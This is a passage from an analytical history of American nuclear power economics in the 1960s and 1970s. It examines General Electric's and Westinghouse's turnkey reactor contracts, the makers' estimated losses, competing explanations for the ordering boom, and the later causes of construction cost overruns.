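In one version of the story, told by Montgomery and Quirk, the company's engineers expected to lose money on Oyster Creek but to break even if they could build two more plants like it. If the first plant costs 100 units and the cost per plant falls 20 percent each time the number built doubles, the second costs 80 and the third about 70, for an average of 83. A company that charged 83 for each plant would lose 17 on the first, gain 3 on the second and gain 13 on the third, and so roughly break even.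 If costs fell 10 percent per doubling instead, it would need to charge about 92 to break even.

Oyster Creek's price was much further below its eventual cost. Jersey Central reported a cost of $91 million, and a later estimate puts General Electric's cost at $170 million, so the utility paid about 54 percent of it. Even if costs had fallen 20 percent with each doubling of the number of plants built, General Electric would have needed to build nineteen identical plants at that price to break even, but it sold seven turnkey plants in all.

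The two bets also worked against each other. People learn most from repeating a job, but the makers kept increasing the size of the reactors they sold to save money, so many of their plants were partly new designs.

### Doubts inside General Electric

Charlie Elston, a steam turbine engineer quoted by Wise, shared the skepticism of Karl Cohen, who had urged the company in 1963 to scale up more slowly. Elston had learned in his own business that moving too fast to benefit from experience led to trouble. He blamed executives "from Appliance", including chief executive Fred Borch, who had spent his career marketing consumer products. Elston said they had accepted the Boston Consulting Group's idea that "you gain cost leadership by volume production" without realizing how much bigger reactors were than appliances. Jim Young, who once ran the nuclear department, agreed in 1977 that "the whole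 industry allowed the technology to move too fast".

Young spoke long after the losses were known, and Elston also seems to have been looking back, so their comments are weaker evidence than Cohen's 1963 advice. Their comments also concern a different mistake. None of the three accused General Electric of deceiving its customers. They thought its managers believed their own forecasts, in which case the turnkey price misled the seller as well as the buyers.

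### How much the makers lost

The most detailed loss estimates come from Montgomery and Quirk. For each plant, they compared the cost the utility reported with what the plant probably cost the maker, using *Power Plant Capital Costs* (WASH-1345), an AEC report of October 1974. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Plant | Cost reported by utility | Estimated cost to maker | Estimated loss | Reported cost as share of estimated cost |
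|---|---|---|---|---|
| **General Electric** | | | | |
| Oyster Creek | 91 | 170 | 79 | 54% |
| Dresden 2 and 3 | 230 | 413 | 183 | 56% |
| Millstone 1 | 97 | 182 | 85 | 53% |
| Quad Cities 1 and 2 | 250 | 448 | 198 | 56% |
| Monticello | 105 | 168 | 63 | 63% |
| *Total* | *773* | *1,381* | *608* | *56%* |
| **Westinghouse** | | | | |
| San Onofre 1 | 97 | 131 | 34 | 74% |
| Connecticut Yankee | 92 | 149 | 57 | 62% |
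| Ginna | 83 | 161 | 78 | 52% |
| Robinson 2 | 78 | 179 | 101 | 44% |
| Point Beach 1 and 2 | 128 | 329 | 201 | 39% |
| *Total* | *478* | *949* | *471* | *50%* |
| **Both companies** | **1,251** | **2,330** | **1,079** | **54%** |

These figures are very rough. The estimated costs come from a computer model by the engineering firm United Engineers, not from the makers' books, and the firm's earlier estimates for the AEC had been inaccurate. Montgomery and Quirk call the losses "at best, educated guesses". The reported costs also include more than the contract prices. Oyster Creek's is well above the $66 million in the contract, probably because it includes interest and Jersey Central's own spending.

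The total is easier to believe than the individual rows. Another researcher, William Mooz, corresponded with executives of both companies and arrived at a combined loss of about $1 billion, and Wise gives the same figure. Walker says only that the losses were in the hundreds of millions.

The Westinghouse rows fit the view that competition drove prices down. Westinghouse sold San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee before General Electric cut its price at Oyster Creek, and their owners paid 74 and 62 percent of the estimated cost. For the three projects Westinghouse sold after the cut, the owners' share was between 39 and 52 percent. But the first two plants were also finished earlier, so they may have escaped some of the later increases in construction costs. General Electric's plants show no similar decline in the owners' share. Wise concludes that the learning curve was negative, with bigger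 overruns on later and larger projects. The table supports this somewhat for Westinghouse and very little for General Electric.

General Electric disclosed its turnkey losses to shareholders. In its annual report for 1966, it said that construction costs had "risen very sharply over the levels estimated" when it took most of the turnkey orders, and that it would lose more on those still unfinished. In the next year's report, it called the orders "a major factor in keeping this business from being profitable".

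### When the costs rose

Montgomery and Quirk think the main weakness of the loss-leader story is its timing. Westinghouse told Mooz that its overruns had four causes: labor costs, falling productivity, more expensive licensing and the new environmental movement. It said labor costs had risen about 5 percent a year before 1967 and 30 percent a year afterward. All four became serious only after the makers had stopped offering turnkey contracts. If so, General Electric and Westinghouse could not have known in 1965 how far below cost they were selling. Montgomery and Quirk found no evidence that the makers had information about these trends that utilities lacked.

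Two pieces of evidence partly support the loss-leader view. General Electric expected from the start that its price for Oyster Creek would not cover its costs. Its report to shareholders for 1966 also described a sharp rise in construction costs that had already happened, which is hard to reconcile with Westinghouse's account of trouble starting in 1967. General Electric had a reason to blame its losses on outside costs, but it had no reason to report the increase before it happened.

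But the planned loss was probably much smaller than the eventual one. If General Electric set the $66 million price to break even over three plants, with costs falling 20 percent per doubling, it must have expected the first plant, Oyster Creek, to cost about $79 million. The planned loss on that plant would then have been $13 million, about a sixth of the loss in the table. The rest would have come from mistakes about size and learning, and from unforeseen cost increases. The billion-dollar total is therefore a poor guide to the discount the makers meant to offer.

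A utility that budgeted $122 per kilowatt for a plant without a guaranteed price had made little allowance for the kind of overrun that the maker would have absorbed under a turnkey contract. It would have made this mistake whether General Electric had priced its turnkey plants as loss leaders or had misjudged its costs.

The view explains the later orders less well. After falling to 8 in 1969, reactor orders climbed to 38 in 1972 and 37 in 1973, by Montgomery and Quirk's count. Utilities ordering in 1972 already expected to pay $420 per kilowatt, more than three times the turnkey price, so they can't have been relying on the bids of 1963 to 1966. Bupp and Derian argued that the industry had persuaded itself again, this time that it understood the causes of the early overruns and had dealt with them. That may be right, but it attributes the orders to optimism in general and gives turnkey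 prices little part.

The buyers of 1967 also had warnings. Sporn's critique had been public since 1964. In April 1967 the president of the National Coal Association used General Electric's latest annual report to argue that coal was more competitive than turnkey prices implied. He had an interest in promoting coal, but any utility could read the report, and utilities still ordered 31 reactors that year. Some may have ignored the warnings, while others may have understood the risk and judged that they could bear it at lower cost than a reactor maker could.

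## The view that the contracts were a sensible way to share risk

Montgomery and Quirk proposed an alternative to the loss-leader story in 1978. A utility that ordered a reactor without a price guarantee in 1967 may have known that the cost could rise, and accepted that risk because it could bear it more easily than General Electric or Westinghouse. *The Turnkey Era in Nuclear Power* (Burness, Montgomery and Quirk, 1980) also analyzed the fixed-price contracts, and an early version was subtitled "A Case Study in Risk-Sharing Arrangements Involving Regulated Firms".

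Montgomery and Quirk assume that reactor makers and utilities both tried to maximize profit, using the best information they had. They concede that they can only speculate about the companies' motives.

### Technological risk and cost risk

Montgomery and Quirk's account depends on separating two risks: the technological risk that a large reactor might not work properly, and the cost risk that it might work well but cost far more to build than planned.

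The makers had the most to gain from settling whether the technology worked. If Oyster Creek ran well, General Electric could sell dozens of similar plants, while Jersey Central would own one good plant. Every other utility could wait and learn from the result for free. Montgomery and Quirk therefore describe the turnkey plants as privately financed demonstration projects, which the makers subsidized because they expected to profit once the technology was proven. The makers were taking over work the AEC had been doing with public money. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the agency began to phase out its light-water research and demonstration programs after the turnkey orders came in.

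Utilities, though, were used to bearing cost risk. American utilities had rarely used turnkey contracts. They normally paid whatever a plant cost and recovered the money through their rates. A reactor maker competing with coal had no captive customers to charge for an overrun. On this view, the makers withdrew the guarantee once utilities believed large reactors would work, and the industry went back to its normal practice.

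General Electric and Westinghouse could not keep all the benefit of their turnkey demonstrations. Babcock & Wilcox and Combustion Engineering, which had not paid for any turnkey plants, took 18 of the 68 reactor orders from 1966 through 1968. Gillespie and colleagues trace the two companies' pressurized-water reactors to Westinghouse's original design. But General Electric and Westinghouse still took the other 50 orders, so a demonstration could be worth paying for even if competitors learned from it. Rothwell (1992), in *Can Nuclear Power Compete?*, points out that a reactor maker sells to only about fifty utilities, which makes development costs easier to recover than in most energy research.

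James Krellenstein defends the strategy in the Decouple podcast episode *The Birth of America's Nuclear Power Industry* (2026). According to the episode, the strategy "paid off", since American nuclear capacity doubled roughly every two years between 1962 and 1976 and the fleet is still the world's largest. General Electric and Westinghouse could absorb the losses because they were among the largest industrial companies in the world, and reactors made up less than a tenth of their business. That is a good reason for giving them the technological risk. But the fleet's growth doesn't show that the companies that paid to start it made a profit. Krellenstein also treats the whole loss of about $1 billion as deliberate, although General Electric had probably planned for only a small part of its share.

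Neither the makers nor the utilities took on the full risk of a catastrophic accident. Both makers told Congress in 1956 and 1957 that they were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without protection from liability. Charles Weaver, a Westinghouse vice president, testified that "we cannot risk the financial stability of our company" on a relatively small project. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited compensation for an accident to less than $1 billion and protected the reactor maker as well as the utility. Victims or taxpayers would bear the cost of any damage beyond the limit.

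### What a lasting guarantee would have cost

General Electric could lose money on a few fixed-price plants to win customers. If it had gone on selling them indefinitely, it would have had to charge for the guarantee, as an insurer charges a premium. A few symbols make the argument clearer. Suppose a plant costs *B* to build if all goes well, and there is a probability *p* of an overrun of size *L*. Its average cost is then *B* + *pL*. A maker that promises a fixed price also wants some payment, *v*, for bearing the uncertainty, so:

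turnkey price = *B* + *pL* + *v*

A utility that buys on ordinary terms pays *B* + *pL* on average and bears the uncertainty itself. If bearing it is equivalent to a cost of *u*, the utility should refuse the guarantee when *u* is less than *v*.

Suppose a plant costs $130 per kilowatt if all goes well, with a one-in-four chance of costing $80 more. The average cost is $150. If the maker wants another $10 for bearing the uncertainty, it will charge $160. A utility that buys without the guarantee will pay either $130 or $210, but on average it will pay $10 less than the guaranteed price.

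The maker had good reason to want a large *v*. An insurer can predict its total claims when its customers' misfortunes are unrelated, but higher wages or stricter licensing would raise the cost of every reactor under construction. A company with seven fixed-price plants could lose money on all of them at once. A utility with one reactor and several coal plants had less at stake, and it could spread an overrun over many customers. An overrun of $80 per kilowatt on a 500-megawatt plant would be $40 million. Divided among a million customers over thirty years, that is about $1.33 a year each, before interest.

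General Electric and Westinghouse do not seem to have charged such a premium. In January 1967, utilities expected to pay about the same for the previous year's turnkey plants as for those without a guarantee. This fits the idea that the guarantee was part of the makers' subsidy. A premium large enough to cover the actual overruns would have nearly doubled the price.

It is less clear that the guarantee ended because buyers no longer needed it. According to Decouple, utilities pushed to abandon turnkey contracts. Some may have wanted more control over the design of their plants, but they had little financial reason to turn down free insurance. General Electric told its shareholders that the orders were losing money, and AIER attributes the end of the offer to losses. Those losses could have led the makers to withdraw the guarantee even if utilities were still worried about costs.

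A larger difficulty is that *u* was small partly because the utility could pass an overrun on to its customers. If the customers' burden is *c*, utilities and customers together gain from giving up the guarantee only if *u* + *c* is less than *v*. Spreading the cost over a million households may keep *c* small, but those households were not parties to the contract, and a utility could find the arrangement attractive even when its customers lost money.

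The calculation also treats the chance and size of an overrun as fixed, when both depend partly on who pays. Lester and Crocker (1987), in *The Economic Organization of Nuclear Plant Projects*, explain that a builder has the strongest incentive to work efficiently under a fixed price, and a weaker one under a contract that reimburses costs and adds a fixed fee. General Electric paid for wasted hours under a turnkey contract, whereas the utility usually paid for them under an ordinary one. Few utilities managed their own construction or engineering, so they were often poorly placed to prevent an overrun, even though they may have been the best able to bear it.

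Lester and Crocker also give a reason not to assume that a type of contract is efficient just because it is normal practice. In a competitive industry, firms that use wasteful contracts tend to lose business to firms that use better ones. Utilities were largely shielded from competition, so an inefficient type of contract could remain standard for decades.

Still, reactors were hard to buy at a fixed price. As Lester and Crocker note, the more uncertain a project is, the harder it is to write a contract that covers everything that might go wrong. Rothwell thinks no fixed price could have allowed for the later changes in safety regulation, and he sees reimbursing costs as a way to cope with incomplete designs for ever-larger reactors. He suggests fixed prices could return if the government approved standard designs in advance, which would remove much of the uncertainty before anyone signed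 a contract.

### What a fixed price leaves out

Even a free guarantee had a drawback for the buyer. Because a turnkey contract fixed only the price of building the plant, the builder had a reason to choose cheaper parts even if they would cost the owner more later. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the consequences.

Suppose the builder can save $1 million by using cheaper pumps that will cost the owner an extra $200,000 a year in repairs and lost output. At a yearly capital charge of 12 percent, the extra $1 million for better pumps would cost the owner only $120,000 a year, so the owner would choose to pay it. But the builder has already agreed on a price, so it keeps the $1 million if it chooses the cheaper pumps. Montgomery and Quirk conclude that a utility might sensibly prefer an ordinary contract even if the plant cost more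 to build.

This problem was probably mildest while the makers were still trying to prove their reactors. A plant that kept breaking down would have put off other buyers, and Lester and Crocker note that a company is less likely to exploit a customer when it expects to make many more sales. The problem would have grown if turnkey contracts had become permanent and the makers no longer needed a working plant to show buyers.

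The early record shows little sign of skimping. San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee, the first two large turnkey plants to open, produced about 70 percent of their maximum output from 1969 through 1974, compared with roughly 55 percent for coal units that opened in the same year. This is weak evidence, since reactor fuel is cheap and utilities therefore have more reason to keep a reactor running than a coal unit. Westinghouse may also have had less reason to skimp on these two plants than on those it sold after Oyster Creek. One of its executives told William Mooz that San Onofre had made "a good profit" and Connecticut Yankee a modest one, though the cost model behind the AEC's estimates put their combined loss at $91 million.

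The makers did guarantee one running cost, the price of fuel. General Electric promised fuel prices for up to 12 years at some plants, including Oyster Creek and Browns Ferry, and both companies kept offering fixed-price fuel after they stopped selling turnkey plants. General Electric's guarantees don't necessarily contradict the idea that cost risk belonged with utilities, because it generally bought ahead to cover its fuel promises, which it could not do for the construction labor it would need several years later. Westinghouse mostly did not buy ahead, and its fuel contracts got it into serious trouble, so at least one of the two makers was not assigning risks as carefully as the theory implies.

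### Reasons to pay more for a reactor

Montgomery and Quirk argue that a utility could reasonably choose a reactor even if its electricity cost slightly more than a coal plant's, partly because a more expensive plant enlarged the utility's rate base. If regulators allow a 7 percent return and the utility can raise money at 6 percent, each extra $100 of investment earns its shareholders $1 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at $180 per kilowatt would add $50 million more to the rate base than a coal plant at $130, and $500,000 more a year to profits. In the first comparison of coal and nuclear costs above, the reactor's electricity cost $1.10 more per kilowatt of capacity each year, so customers would pay an extra $1.1 million a year while shareholders gained.

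But this incentive was probably weak in 1966 and 1967. Utilities that bought without a guarantee expected to pay an average of $122 per kilowatt for reactors ordered in 1966 and $148 for those ordered in 1967, which was within the range for coal plants. A reactor that costs the same to build as a coal plant adds no more to the rate base. The incentive fits the orders of the early 1970s better, because by then utilities knew that reactors cost more. It may also have made earlier buyers worry less about overruns, since a commission might let them earn a return on the extra spending.

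Another reason to buy a reactor was protection against rising fossil-fuel prices. A utility that burned only coal could suffer badly if coal became scarce or expensive, and a reactor spread that risk. The protection proved valuable. Among plants that opened in 1968, the average fuel cost of coal units rose from 2.65 mills per kilowatt-hour in 1969 to 3.55 in 1973, while that of reactors fell from 1.72 to 1.68. Coal prices had been nearly constant for many years, but they began to rise in the late 1960s, partly because of new standards for miners' health and safety.

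Utilities also considered nuclear power clean, and expected less trouble with air pollution and finding sites. Local opposition to the reactor planned at Bodega Bay should have made them less confident about finding sites.

Coal plants were becoming more expensive to build. Montgomery and Quirk put the increase at 15 percent or more a year by the end of the turnkey period. The table gives average construction costs per kilowatt for new plants, by the year they opened. It leaves out turnkey reactors, whose reported costs were too low, and units added to existing plants.

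| Year opened | Coal | Reactors without a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | $117 | none |
| 1969 | $140 | $262 |
| 1970 | $157 | none |
| 1971 | $128 | $181 |
| 1972 | $174 | $274 |
| 1973 | $204 | $293 |
| 1974 | $230 | $347 |

The averages cover few plants, and the reactor averages for 1969 and 1971 each come from a single plant. The cost of coal plants nearly doubled in six years, or about 12 percent a year. But coal plants that opened in 1968 still cost close to the bottom of the earlier range of $110 to $160, so a utility ordering in 1966 could have seen the increase only in new bids and estimates.

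Montgomery and Quirk suggest that, in hindsight, many of these utilities may have made the right choice. They calculate that in 1974 electricity from coal plants opened the year before cost 18.42 mills per kilowatt-hour, including construction, compared with 14.56 mills from reactors of the same age. That difference owes a good deal to a 300 percent rise in the price of coal for immediate delivery that year, so a utility could have been wrong about construction costs in 1966 and still have chosen the cheaper option. The comparison also covers only reactors that had already opened, and the first plants finished from any year's orders tended to be the cheapest.

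### Orders before results

Most utilities did not wait for the turnkey plants' results before ordering reactors, though one would expect them to if the plants were demonstrations. Utilities ordered more than 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, before San Onofre or Connecticut Yankee had begun commercial operation. About 45 utilities had ordered or built nuclear plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation in late 1969.

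Montgomery and Quirk reply that reports of good progress at San Onofre and Connecticut Yankee had reduced utilities' doubts about the technology. Such reports could show that a company was able to build a large reactor on schedule, but not that the reactor would run reliably for years. The reports also revealed little about the cost risk that utilities were about to take on, because the owners of both plants were paying fixed prices. Montgomery and Quirk acknowledge that the first surge of orders came when there was little experience of building large reactors under ordinary contracts.

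They also mention encouraging cost reports from Nine Mile Point, a New York reactor under construction without a fixed price. It had cost $262 per kilowatt by the time it opened in 1969, compared with $163 for Oyster Creek, a slightly smaller plant that opened the same year. A utility that relied on the early reports when ordering in 1967 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about costs.

Montgomery and Quirk found no evidence that the makers had special knowledge of future wages or regulation, but the makers did know more than buyers about their own costs. General Electric knew how much of the Oyster Creek price depended on selling more plants, and it saw the bills as construction went on, while other utilities saw mainly the price. But it gave buyers a strong hint about those costs when it stopped offering fixed prices in June 1966. Most of that year's nuclear announcements came after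 June, and most were for plants without a guaranteed price. Those buyers could have asked why General Electric, which knew the most about reactor costs, would no longer guarantee a price.

Utilities could pass on their costs by raising rates, which made them good at bearing cost risk but less careful about measuring it. Rothwell adds that state regulators knew less about the business than the utilities they supervised, so they were poorly placed to catch a bad estimate. Regulators did not always allow higher rates, though. In 1973 a Georgia utility postponed two reactors after regulators refused it a rate increase.

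The buyers' cost estimates are the best evidence of whether they understood the risk they were accepting. A utility that expected to bear overruns should have budgeted for *B* + *pL*, the cost if all went well plus an allowance for what might go wrong. Utilities that bought without a guarantee in 1966 budgeted about as much as those with a fixed price, and Montgomery and Quirk agree that the utilities without a guarantee badly underestimated the cost. Montgomery and Quirk's theory gives good reasons for a utility to bear cost risk, but the utilities of 1966 seem not to have realized how much risk they were taking on.

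## Why the plants cost far more than estimated

The two accounts of the boom first differ over why costs rose. In one, utilities mistook loss-leading prices for costs, so their estimates were too low from the start. In the other, utilities were accepting an ordinary business risk, and their estimates may have been reasonable until later events made them wrong. The cost records partly support both accounts.

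### The overruns by year of order

Montgomery and Quirk grouped the utilities' cost estimates by the year of the order and averaged each group. Grouping plants by when they started is safer than grouping them by when they opened, because plants that open late include more than their share of delayed and expensive ones. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's report to Congress, *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), gives this reason. The figures below are in dollars per kilowatt.

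| Year ordered | First estimate | April 1976 estimate for unfinished plants | Average cost of plants finished by January 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 122 | 429 | 240 |
| 1967 | 148 | 539 | 365 |
| 1968 | 156 | 578 | 460 |
| 1969 | 208 | 701 | not given |
| 1970 | 217 | 501 | not given |

For 1966, the two estimates leave out turnkey plants, while the last column includes them at their estimated cost to the makers.

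The estimate for the 1967 orders grew by a factor of 3.6, from $148 in January 1968 to $539 in April 1976. After adjusting for the 67 percent rise in general prices over those years, it grew by a factor of about 2.2. This slightly understates the real increase, because utilities had spent much of the money in the early 1970s, when a dollar bought more than it did in 1976.

But the $539 covers only the plants still unfinished nine years after the order. The plants ordered in 1967 and finished by January 1977 cost an average of $365, or about 2.5 times the first estimate. If those plants opened around 1974, when general prices were 41 percent higher than in 1968, they cost about 75 percent more than estimated after adjusting for inflation.

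Utilities were slow to recognize how much costs were rising. Their average estimate for plants ordered in 1967 was still $148 per kilowatt in January 1969 and had reached only $237 by January 1972. The AEC's consultants raised their estimate for a 1,000-megawatt plant from $135 per kilowatt to $250 in June 1969 and $350 in January 1971. In January 1972, utilities that had ordered reactors in 1971 still expected to pay about $300.

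### How turnkey prices distort the record

The records list turnkey plants at the price their owners paid, which was about half of the real cost. Any cost series that begins with these plants therefore starts too low and makes the later rise look steeper than it was.

Four turnkey plants opened in 1970: Dresden 2, Ginna, Millstone 1 and Point Beach 1. Their owners reported an average cost of $138 per kilowatt. Adding the makers' estimated losses raises the average to about $284. The table compares both figures with the average for new plants that opened in 1974, none of which had a fixed price. General prices rose 27 percent from 1970 to 1974.

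| | Opened 1970 | Opened 1974 | Increase | Increase after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As owners reported it | $138 | $347 | 2.5 times | 2.0 times |
| With the makers' losses added | $284 | $347 | 1.2 times | none |

The owners' figures show the real cost of a reactor doubling in four years, but with the losses added, the cost did not rise. It rose soon afterward, and reactors that opened in 1976 averaged $560, about a third more than the corrected 1970 figure after adjusting for inflation.

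The correction depends on the accuracy of the loss estimates. If the AEC's cost model applied 1974 building practices to plants designed in 1965, it overstated what those plants cost. The few early plants without a fixed price give mixed evidence. Nine Mile Point cost $262 per kilowatt, close to the corrected figure, but Palisades, in Michigan, cost only $181.

If the correction is even roughly right, most of the overrun on the 1967 orders could have come from a first estimate that was about half the true cost, followed by ordinary inflation. General inflation alone would have raised the cost of a plant from $284 per kilowatt in 1970 to about $361 in 1974, and the finished 1967 orders cost $365. This fits the loss-leader view, but it does not show that a careful buyer could have known the true cost in 1967, because some of the $284 came from wage increases and licensing demands over the next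 three years.

Later writers often used the uncorrected figures. In 1978 Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, reported in *Science* that its six large reactors produced electricity for roughly 40 percent less than its coal plants. Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant and a leading critic of official cost forecasts, pointed out in *Dismal Science Meets Dismal Subject* (1985) that General Electric had built four of the six as loss leaders. His own figures have a similar problem. He estimated that real construction costs rose about sixfold from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, from a starting point of $150 to $200 per kilowatt, but turnkey plants dominate the records for those early years. If reactors then really cost about $284 per kilowatt, the increase was closer to fourfold.

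International comparisons also mix prices with costs. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, compared costs in seven countries and found that they fell rapidly until the late 1960s, then began to rise just as rapidly. He treats the reversal as a disruption to a technology that had been getting cheaper. But in the United States, the reversal came at about the time reactor makers stopped subsidizing their customers, so part of the earlier fall was in the price utilities paid, not in the cost of building the plants.

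Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, compared overnight costs, which exclude interest, for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those ever built. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods, and concluded that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". According to Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, their American figures rise from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000. If the low figure reflects turnkey plants whose owners paid 54 percent of the cost, those plants actually cost about $1,850 per kilowatt, and the increase was sixfold rather than elevenfold.

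Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed the conclusion in the same journal, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*. They objected that overnight costs leave out the expense of long construction times and that the underlying data were not public. They also noted that only South Korea's costs seemed to have fallen in the modern era, and that its figures came from the national utility without an independent audit. They thought the falling costs of American turnkey plants of 600 to 800 megawatts in the mid-1960s were little guide to the costs of 1,000-megawatt reactors after 1970. They did not mention the makers' losses on the turnkey plants, which are a stronger reason to distrust that part of the series.

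If similar reactors cost much less to build in some other countries, then something besides the basic technology drove up American costs, although the comparison doesn't show what.

### Too many orders at once

Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increases at American plants before 1970 to bottlenecks, as manufacturers, construction crews and regulators all had more work than they could handle. They think new safety and environmental requirements mattered most from 1970 on. They based this on a history of the industry and did not test it statistically, because they thought there were too few plants, with too many differences among them, to get reliable results.

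The strain is easiest to measure in licensing. Four reactors were waiting for construction permits at the end of 1965, and 26 at the end of 1967. The table gives the average number of months from application to permit. Opponents called intervenors, who included environmental groups, states and municipalities, formally contested some of the applications at a hearing. The last two columns count applications, some of which covered more than one reactor, with the number in parentheses.

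| Year of application | All reactors | Uncontested applications | Contested applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 11.9 | 8.7 (7) | 13.8 (6) |
| 1967 | 13.5 | 13.7 (10) | 13.0 (11) |
| 1968 | 27.2 | 16.0 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| 1969 | 23.5 | 41.0 (1) | 25.0 (8) |
| 1970 | 38.4 | 28.3 (3) | 40.8 (9) |

Uncontested reviews took more than three times as long for 1970 applications as for 1966 ones, which suggests that intervenors did not cause most of the delay. Only three of the 1970 applications went uncontested, so that year's average is unreliable, and Montgomery and Quirk add that the AEC's staff probably spent longer on every application once it had to prepare for possible objections. Still, much of the increase came before the agency had to consider environmental or antitrust questions.

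A shortage of reviewers does not explain the whole pattern either. Utilities sought permits for 26 reactors in 1967 but only 11 in 1969, which should have given the staff a chance to catch up. Yet applications filed in 1970 took longer to review than any before them.

The factories and building sites were also overloaded. The Joint Committee warned in 1967 that manufacturers might have trouble delivering equipment on time, and Babcock & Wilcox soon did. In March 1970 the trade magazine *Electrical World* reported a study of reactor delays, which listed labor trouble at 28 plants, licensing at 25, late pressure vessels at 21, public opposition at 16, construction problems at 16 and scheduling at 6. Later that year the president of Westinghouse's power systems business blamed much of the delay on the orders of 1966 and 1967, and predicted that once those were filled, plants would consistently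 take five years from order to operation.

According to the Office of Technology Assessment, construction alone took about 60 months for nuclear plants that received permits in 1966 and an average of 120 months for those that received them between 1971 and 1974. Some utilities were by then deliberately slowing construction because demand for electricity had weakened, but plants without long deliberate delays took only about ten months less. Coal plants, which used many of the same construction trades, took 58 months at the start of the period and 60 at the end.

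Delay also adds less to the real cost of a plant than it appears to in the published figures. The Office of Technology Assessment gives an example with 7 percent inflation, a 12 percent interest rate and nuclear components that rise in price 2 percentage points faster than inflation. In this example, stretching construction from 8 years to 12 raises the final cost by half in current dollars but by only 14 percent in constant dollars. Delay alone therefore doesn't explain a doubling of real cost, which requires more work or more expensive work.

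### New rules and their opponents

The amount of work did increase. Construction labor rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt for a plant started in 1967 to an average of 21.6 hours for sixteen plants due to open between 1982 and 1985, according to engineering studies collected by the Office of Technology Assessment. Engineering and field supervision rose from 1.3 hours per kilowatt in 1967 to 9.2 in 1980. Materials increased less. Cable, for example, went from about 2,000 feet per megawatt to 5,000. In one example, steel supports for a nuclear plant cost two to three times as much as supports of the same quality for an ordinary building, almost entirely because of inspection and paperwork.

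Many of these demands came from new rules. In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal court ruled that the AEC had to consider all of a plant's environmental effects before licensing it. The agency then required new environmental statements for every plant not yet operating, and by October 1972 *Electrical World* estimated that 48 plants had suffered delays. The AEC was also tightening its safety standards, and it applied some of the new ones to plants already under construction.

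In 1974 the AEC estimated that the safety and environmental design changes it had required between 1971 and 1973 directly added about $90 per kilowatt to the cost of a large plant ordered in 1973. Utilities ordering that year expected to pay about $366 more per kilowatt than utilities ordering in 1970 had first expected, so the design changes account for about a quarter of the increase, not counting any delay or rebuilding they caused.

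The effect of intervenors on costs is harder to judge. In 1974 Bupp, Derian and two colleagues found that plants with long licensing reviews cost considerably more, while construction time made no significant difference. They concluded that opponents were using the licensing process to make utilities pay what the opponents saw as the true social cost of nuclear power. Montgomery and Quirk thought this overstated the intervenors' influence. They knew of no case in which a licensing board had refused a permit, and found that intervenors rarely got a plant moved or redesigned. Intervenors did succeed in securing environmental and antitrust reviews that every later applicant had to go through.

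Real construction costs had already doubled before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which some writers treat as the turning point. Ted Nordhaus emphasizes the accident in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, writing that the costs of plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, "went through the roof". The earlier rise appears in Komanoff's data, which the Office of Technology Assessment presents in 1982 dollars, excluding interest. Plants that received construction permits around 1967 cost $400 to $500 per kilowatt, and those that received them in 1970 and 1971 cost $900 to $1,300. Utilities generally finished the second group between 1976 and 1978. Low turnkey prices in the first group cannot account for much of the rise, since most of those plants opened after 1971, when few turnkey plants were left to finish.

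### Designs that were not finished

The remaining explanation is that utilities bought large reactors before anyone had fully designed one. Montgomery and Quirk found that the AEC's first cost estimate rested on a poorly defined design and an incomplete list of materials. One reason the consultants nearly doubled the estimate in 1969 was that they had revised their description of the plant, partly to include more safety systems. A utility that budgeted from the earlier description left out equipment its plant would need.

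Some early plants also needed rebuilding for reasons that had little to do with new rules. Reports in *Electrical World* in 1972 attributed delays and reconstruction at Indian Point 2, in New York, and Surry 1, in Virginia, partly to inadequate original designs. The Office of Technology Assessment traced some of the industry's problems to "the immaturity of the technology".

Immature designs do not fully explain the high costs, because costs kept rising as utilities built more plants to the same designs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found this for the four standard American designs with the most installed capacity, and in three cases the first plant was the cheapest. A first plant sold on a turnkey contract would look cheap because its price did not reflect the full cost of building it, but costs also rose between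 later plants that a single utility meant to be nearly identical. Florida Power & Light's second St. Lucie reactor, finished in 1983, cost about 50 percent more in real terms than the first, finished in 1976. Commonwealth Edison expected its Byron reactors to cost about 90 percent more than the similar pair it had completed at Zion a decade earlier.

Eash-Gates and colleagues note that plants with the same reactor model still differed in the rest of their design and construction. They also found that 72 percent of the increase in the cost of one Westinghouse design between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings at the site. These results cover a period after the 1967 orders first ran over budget, but they show that repeating a reactor design did little to control costs when most of the work took place in engineering offices and on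 building sites.

### What the statistical studies found

Several researchers have tried to separate these influences with regression, a method that estimates how cost varies with one factor while others stay fixed. Mooz (1978), in *Cost analysis of light water reactor power plants*, a study for the RAND Corporation, had usable cost data for 39 of the roughly 60 plants then operating. He found that:

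- cost rose by about $140 per kilowatt a year in constant dollars, after allowing for the other factors;
- cost fell by about 10 percent each time an architect-engineer doubled the number of plants it had built;
- each extra megawatt of size saved about $0.22 per kilowatt;
- a location in the Northeast added about $130 per kilowatt, and cooling towers added about $90.

Buying a 1,000-megawatt reactor instead of a 500-megawatt one thus saved about $110 per kilowatt, less than costs rose in a single year. General Electric had based its prices on economies of scale, which existed but were too small to offset rising costs. Learning was also slower than the company had assumed. Komanoff, using 46 reactors, found a saving of only 7 percent per doubling of experience, compared with the 20 percent in the story of the Oyster Creek bid.

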